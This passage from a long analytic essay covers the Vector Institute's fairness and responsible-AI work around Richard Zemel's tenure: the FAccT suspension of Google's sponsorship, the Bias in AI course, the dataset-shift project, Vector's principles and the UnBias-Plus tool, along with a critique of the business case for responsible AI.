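The conference also suspended Google's sponsorship. Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its ethical AI team, in February 2021. Her colleague Timnit Gebru had left the previous December after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Gebru had co-founded FAccT, Mitchell was a co-chair of that year's programme, and the conference had accepted the disputed paper.

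Michael Ekstrand, a sponsorship co-chair, explained in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* that the executive committee had decided Google's sponsorship in 2021 would not serve the community and would hinder the conference's strategic plan. In Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, he called the suspension a pause while the conference revised its policy, and said Google could be considered again the next year on the same terms as anyone else. DeepMind, which had the same owner as Google, stayed on the list of sponsors.

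Google was also one of Vector's largest sponsors, which makes Zemel's view of the decision of interest, but neither outlet mentions him. Ekstrand attributed the decision to the executive committee, not the general chairs. There is no good basis for crediting or blaming Zemel for it.

### From fairness to a wider label

By then fairness had an official place in Vector's research. In its June 2020 strategy, the institute named five areas for the next three years: health care, sequential decision making, generative models, the theory of machine learning, and "security, privacy, and fairness". Although fairness was only part of one area, its inclusion was a clear change from the launch release. Zemel, who was research director at the time, presumably had a say in the strategy, but the institute credited it to a broad consultation with researchers, companies and public bodies. The institute chose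 Pitassi to represent the fifth area in its 2020-21 report.

The scope of "responsible AI" was already widening before Zemel left. In August 2020, according to EP&T's *Vector Institute establishes AI engineering team* (2020), the institute asked a new engineering team to help its partners with responsible AI, including governance, explainability and security as well as fairness and privacy.

After 2021 the Vector Institute gave more attention to the risks and testing of powerful AI systems. In 2024 it publicised a paper in the journal *Science* on managing AI risks, by what it called world-leading experts on trust and safety. That year it also benchmarked Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 it followed with a larger benchmark study of AI models from around the world and a playbook for developing AI products responsibly. Both have their own sections in the institute's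 *2024-25 Annual Report* (2026).

Vector researchers continued to work on the older concerns, releasing a tool for neutralising bias in text in 2023. In 2026 the institute listed under "Trustworthy AI" a medical model that predicts how long patients will go before a particular event and is designed so that people can understand its predictions. Zemel had earlier told U of T News that doctors and lawyers needed systems that could explain themselves.

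But the "Trustworthy AI" label is a poor guide to what Vector studied. Vector also applied it on its website to a 2021 article about technology in the food chain and to the announcement of a new professor of natural language processing. The 2025 playbook and benchmark study do not have the label. The number of labelled articles is therefore weak evidence of whether work on fairness grew or shrank after Zemel left.

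Zemel's view of the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe is also unclear. In his interviews with U of T News, IT World Canada and RBC Borealis, he talked about bias, privacy and the need for explanations, but did not raise the subject. All three interviews date from his years as research director, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks now.

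## Teaching responsible AI to companies

The Vector Institute shared its research with companies through courses, private meetings with researchers, and joint projects in which sponsors' employees worked alongside Vector's people for months. In 2020-21, Zemel's last full year as research director, Vector counted 4,227 participants in its industry programmes. Of these, 423 attended seminars on new techniques and 37 took certificate courses in machine learning. Companies also held 18 private meetings with researchers about specific problems, such as how to improve a chatbot.

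The joint projects involved 211 people from 22 sponsors. After one project, on language models, the insurer Manulife set up its own training academy and hired a Vector researcher. In another, with the telecommunications company TELUS, a model that controlled a data centre's cooling cut the centre's yearly electricity use by almost 12 per cent in a pilot test, according to the Vector Institute's *2021–2022 Annual Report* (2023).

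### The Bias in AI course

In February 2021 Vector started Bias in AI, a five-week online course for small and medium-sized enterprises. The National Research Council, a federal agency, helped pay for it. *Bias in AI Program* (Woods, 2022), an article for Vector's website, explained that smaller companies were using more AI but found it hard to keep up with research on bias. The first run filled before it began, with 26 people from 10 companies. Eighteen people from six companies took the course in early 2022.

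The participants trained a text generator, using the early language models GPT-2 and BERT, and an image classifier. They studied what made each one biased, then tried methods for reducing the bias. Every company finished with a project from its own work.

One guest lecturer was Parinaz Sobhani, head of machine learning at Georgian, an investment firm that sponsors Vector. She published her lecture as Georgian's *Seven Principles of Building Fair Machine Learning Systems*. Her main example was Turnitin, whose software many schools use to detect plagiarism. Turnitin wanted to catch students who pay other people to write their essays, so it built a model that compared each essay with the student's earlier ones.

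The model used no demographic data, but Sobhani, who is not a native English speaker, worried that it might be biased against students like her. Turnitin did not know the students' native languages, so the team used software to guess them from the writing. The team used these guesses only to test the model.

The team found a bias against non-native speakers and traced it to the training data. Because there were few known cases of this kind of cheating, the team had made artificial ones by combining similar essays from two different students. To correct the bias, it made these cases only from native speakers' essays. Sobhani called this a "pretty simple solution", but she gave no error rates from before or after the change. The change could also create the opposite bias, since a model trained only on cases of cheating by native speakers might learn to treat a non-native style as a sign of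 honesty.

One of the two final projects on record from 2022 was by Armilla, a company that tests and audits other companies' models. It examined whether men and women in a set of personnel data had been promoted fairly. Armilla's chief executive, Dan Adamson, told Woods that the results raised ethical and technical issues, and that the team had tried corrections such as retraining the model. Woods did not report what the team found about the promotions.

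EthicalAI, a consultancy, worked on datasets of faces in which some groups are rare. It used a generative model to make variations of existing faces, which a company could add to a dataset before training another model on it. Thor Jonsson, a co-founder, said this did not require him to label each picture as a man or a woman. The idea is sensible, but the generator is also trained on few faces from the rare groups, so it may draw them badly for the same reason that a classifier recognises them badly.

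Adamson praised the course for covering governance and business ethics as well as technique, and Jonsson said it had advanced his team's understanding. Both companies already sold services in responsible AI, so they were not typical. Their praise also doesn't show what the course achieved, and Vector seems to have published no test of whether participants' models became less biased and no follow-up on whether any company changed a product. The closest thing to a lasting effect is that EthicalAI later tried its method on three-dimensional images.

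### Dataset shift and the Trustworthy AI project

Even a model that is fair and accurate when a company tests it can fail later because the world has changed. This problem is called dataset shift, and the pandemic made it urgent. In May 2020 Vector started a seven-month project on it, in which five Vector researchers and staff worked with ten employees of sponsors. The technical report *Understanding Dataset Shift and Potential Remedies* (Ataei, Erdogdu et al., 2021) describes the project in detail. Vector's annual report counts six sponsors, but the technical report lists employees of seven: BMO, CIBC, Intact, Manulife, PwC, Sun Life and Thomson Reuters.

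Ataei and colleagues distinguished three kinds of shift. Suppose a lender trained a model before the pandemic. If many more restaurant workers now apply for loans, the inputs have changed, which is covariate shift. If more borrowers default but the defaulters look much as they did before, the mix of outcomes has changed, which is label shift. If restaurant workers used to be safe borrowers and no longer are, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is concept shift. Concept shift can force the lender to retrain the model from scratch.

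One group practised on 1,460 records of house sales in Iowa. It treated houses built up to 2000 as the old data and later ones as the new data, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does better than chance on houses it has not seen, the two sets differ. The group then retrained its price model, giving each old house a weight of

$$\beta(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

where $P_S(x)$ and $P_T(x)$ are how common houses with features $x$ are in the old and new data. A kind of house that is four times as common in the new data therefore counts four times as much in training. The two sets have to overlap, because no weight helps if the old data contains no houses of a certain kind.

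The correction did not always improve the predictions. A second group, forecasting shop sales, found that continually updated models predicted better under concept shift than fixed ones. A third group found that an image-recognition method performed much worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. These mixed results were probably more useful to the companies than uniformly good ones, because they showed that no single correction works everywhere.

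But the groups used public data, not the companies' own, and *Responding to major shifts in data* (Woods, 2021) said the methods could save money "if put into production". The best evidence that a company did more with the methods comes from CIBC. *CIBC Analytics Day Recap* (Woods, 2022) reported that, according to a Vector director, the bank was developing the project's insights further. However, the CIBC scientist who led the house-price group had left the bank by August 2021, and presumably took some of the expertise with him.

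For 2021-22 Vector planned another joint project, Trustworthy AI, in which sponsors would identify good practices and develop examples of responsible use. The project started, and its main product was probably a series of plain-language papers from March 2022, although Vector did not explicitly connect them to the project. The examples seem never to have appeared in public.

Sponsors contributed to the paper on interpretability, or how well people can understand what a model does. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Woods (2022) repeated Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether a patient should choose a machine surgeon that nobody understands and that cures 90 per cent of patients, or a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. Woods gave no general answer, but he advised companies that definitely need transparency to build a model people can understand from the start, because explanations added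 afterwards can be plausible and still wrong. This is good advice, though following it may make a company's model less accurate.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Woods, 2022) was for employees without technical training. It advised companies to consider each use separately, keep checking for bias after release, involve people with different backgrounds, and let experts who suspect bias overrule a model in high-stakes cases.

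Woods gave "staffing decisions" as an example of a lower-stakes use, which is a poor choice if it includes hiring. In *Responsible AI in Financial Services* (2019), TD's report on a discussion with experts, Jodie Wallis of Accenture had named hiring and firing among the decisions a company must be ready to explain. Woods may have meant scheduling shifts, his low-stakes example in the interpretability paper.

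### Zemel's advice to companies

Zemel gave businesses his own advice in the interview with RBC Borealis, which belongs to one of Vector's largest sponsors. He said businesses were trying to move towards a "dashboard" of measures that would show how different decisions affected fairness. He also distinguished equal from equitable treatment. A bank cannot give everyone the same loan, he said, but it can apply its criteria fairly across all groups. His most basic advice was to "look to your data sets", because many of the problems come from how people collected the data.

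Sobhani agreed with much of this in her lecture. She told companies to make fairness measurable, and the measures she mentioned included individual fairness, which Zemel had helped develop in 2012. Zemel told companies to look for bias in their training data, which is where Turnitin's bias came from. Both warned against assuming that deleting sensitive information would solve the problem. Zemel said in the TD discussion that removing data may sometimes be necessary but that a lack of data can also cause problems. Turnitin had this difficulty when it needed to know students' native languages.

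Sobhani and Zemel differed more on who should do the work. Sobhani told companies to write down who monitors a model and who is accountable if it goes wrong, which Zemel did not discuss. She also wanted teams that were diverse in gender, ethnicity, background and skills. Zemel wanted social scientists, because even a diverse team of engineers may include nobody who studies how to define a social group. He was also more interested in unsolved problems, such as how a decision affects a person over time.

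There is little sign that Zemel ran these programmes himself. The Vector Institute (2021) named Sayyed Nezhadi, a doctoral candidate with long experience as a technology executive, as the instructor when it announced the Bias in AI course. It also quoted Shingai Manjengwa, its director of professional development, but did not mention Zemel. He was not an author of the dataset shift report either, and David Fleet, one of his associate directors, was responsible for industry. As research director, Zemel may have advised on both, but his clearest documented contributions to teaching companies are the TD discussion and the RBC Borealis interview.

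### Principles and tools since 2023

In June 2023 the Vector Institute (2023) published six principles for organisations that develop or use AI. They ask a company to:

- benefit people and the planet;
- respect democratic values;
- protect privacy and security;
- keep systems safe for as long as they are in use;
- disclose enough for people to understand and challenge a result;
- accept accountability.

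The first principle also commits a company not to develop lethal autonomous weapons or manipulative ways of holding people's attention. Vector based the principles on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It also drew on its own Managing AI Risk project, whose findings it had presented to sponsors in December 2022.

The principles are voluntary, and Vector called them a starting point. It promised to update its own code of conduct to match, but it does not seem to have published a list of companies that adopted the principles or a way to check whether a company follows them.

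The 2025 playbook turns the principles into advice for five stages of product development and directs teams to software for testing their models. Carolyn Chong, a product manager at Vector, said her team wrote it so that companies would apply responsible AI every day instead of just talking about it. The institute said in its *Annual Report 2024-25* that entrepreneurs and product teams were benefiting from the playbook, but it did not say how many or name a product that a team had changed or abandoned because of it.

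Companies need to do less to use the evaluation study, which mainly helps people choose a model. Vector's engineers tested leading models on 16 benchmarks, including some that its researchers had designed to measure accuracy, reliability and fairness. The institute said people now use those benchmarks globally, but again gave no figures. It also published the code so that others could repeat the tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the code is probably more useful now than the scores.

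On 30 June 2026, the Vector Institute (2026) released UnBias-Plus, a free tool that finds biased language, explains the problem and rewrites the passage. For example, it might change "noncompliant patient refused medication" to "patient declined medication". Anyone can use it in a browser on texts of up to 750 words, and companies can build it into their own systems. Vector recommends it for job descriptions, performance reviews, medical notes and the text used to train AI models.

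The tool works only in English and does not check facts, so a person has to confirm that a rewrite keeps the meaning. It can also correct biased wording without correcting biased decisions. If a company rarely promoted women, using UnBias-Plus to rewrite every performance review would not change its promotion record. Vector does not seem to have published figures on the tool's use since the launch.

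### Is responsible AI good business?

Vector usually tells companies that responsible AI pays. Its *Responsible AI in Action* told potential partners that responsible AI "isn't just ethical — it's good business". In his fairness paper, Woods wrote that trust is key to further adoption. Sponsors have used similar language. Aditya Anne, a data scientist at CIBC, said at the bank's 2022 event that executives and clients would abandon AI they did not trust. A director at Deloitte told RBC Borealis that trustworthy AI was about "responsible competitiveness".

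Sponsors also pay for part of this work. They provided about $9.1 million of Vector's $36.9 million in revenue in the year to March 2025. Cameron Schuler, who ran Vector's work with industry, said in October 2022 on the Georgian Impact Podcast episode *Commercializing AI with Vector Institute’s Cameron Schuler* that work with industry "has to have a practical side", and that Vector's 29 large sponsors cared about how they would benefit. This does not mean sponsors distorted the teaching. Public money helped pay for the Bias in AI course, and Woods warned companies against trusting services that promise to explain any model.

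The best argument for Vector's approach is that companies build and buy the models, so their employees need the skills. In 2024-25 the institute trained more than 5,300 people across all subjects, and more than 175 SMEs took part in FastLane, its programme for smaller companies. A large company can also pass its standards on to suppliers. Anne said CIBC asks companies that sell it AI products whether their data represents the population, which fairness measures they use and how often they check them. A small supplier needs good answers to win the bank's business, but Anne also said the bank cannot check those answers because it has no access to the supplier's data.

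The numbers for fairness are much smaller. The first two runs of the Bias in AI course reached 44 people, over two years in which Vector counted more than 10,500 participants across its industry and public programmes. Some other sessions covered related subjects, such as the governance of models, so 44 is a minimum. But the institute's total reach is a poor measure of how many people learned to find and reduce bias.

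In his account of the CIBC event, Woods wrote that the organisations using AI primarily decide what counts as trustworthy. This leaves a company free to pick a measure its product already meets, an abuse that Moritz Hardt had described. Ori Freiman of the University of Toronto called "Trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" in the title of a talk at a 2022 conference, according to C4eJournal's *Trust and the Ethics of AI* (2022).

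The *Toronto Declaration*, a 2018 statement on human rights and machine learning, offers an alternative. It notes the growing talk of "ethics" and insists on the central role of human rights law, which is binding and gives people a framework for remedies. Vector's programmes offer neither binding rules nor remedies. An instructor can warn a company that a model is biased but cannot stop the company from using it, and anyone the model harms gets no right of appeal.

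Vector wrote in its sixth principle that legislation is necessary. But Canada's new online harms legislation does not propose explicit fixes for bias in AI models, according to BetaKit's *Vector Institute launches open-source AI bias detector*. The legislation requires social media and chatbot services to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk that users see harmful content.

The business case is also weakest where bias is hardest to see. When UnBias-Plus came out, Shaina Raza, a scientist at Vector who works on responsible AI, said that the people whom biased language harms most "are often the last to know it's there". She meant this as a reason to use the tool, but it also weakens the business case for responsibility. Customers may leave a company whose model fails publicly, but a job applicant who never learns that a model was biased has no reason to complain. Vector can help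 willing companies find that kind of bias, but it has little power to make others look for it.
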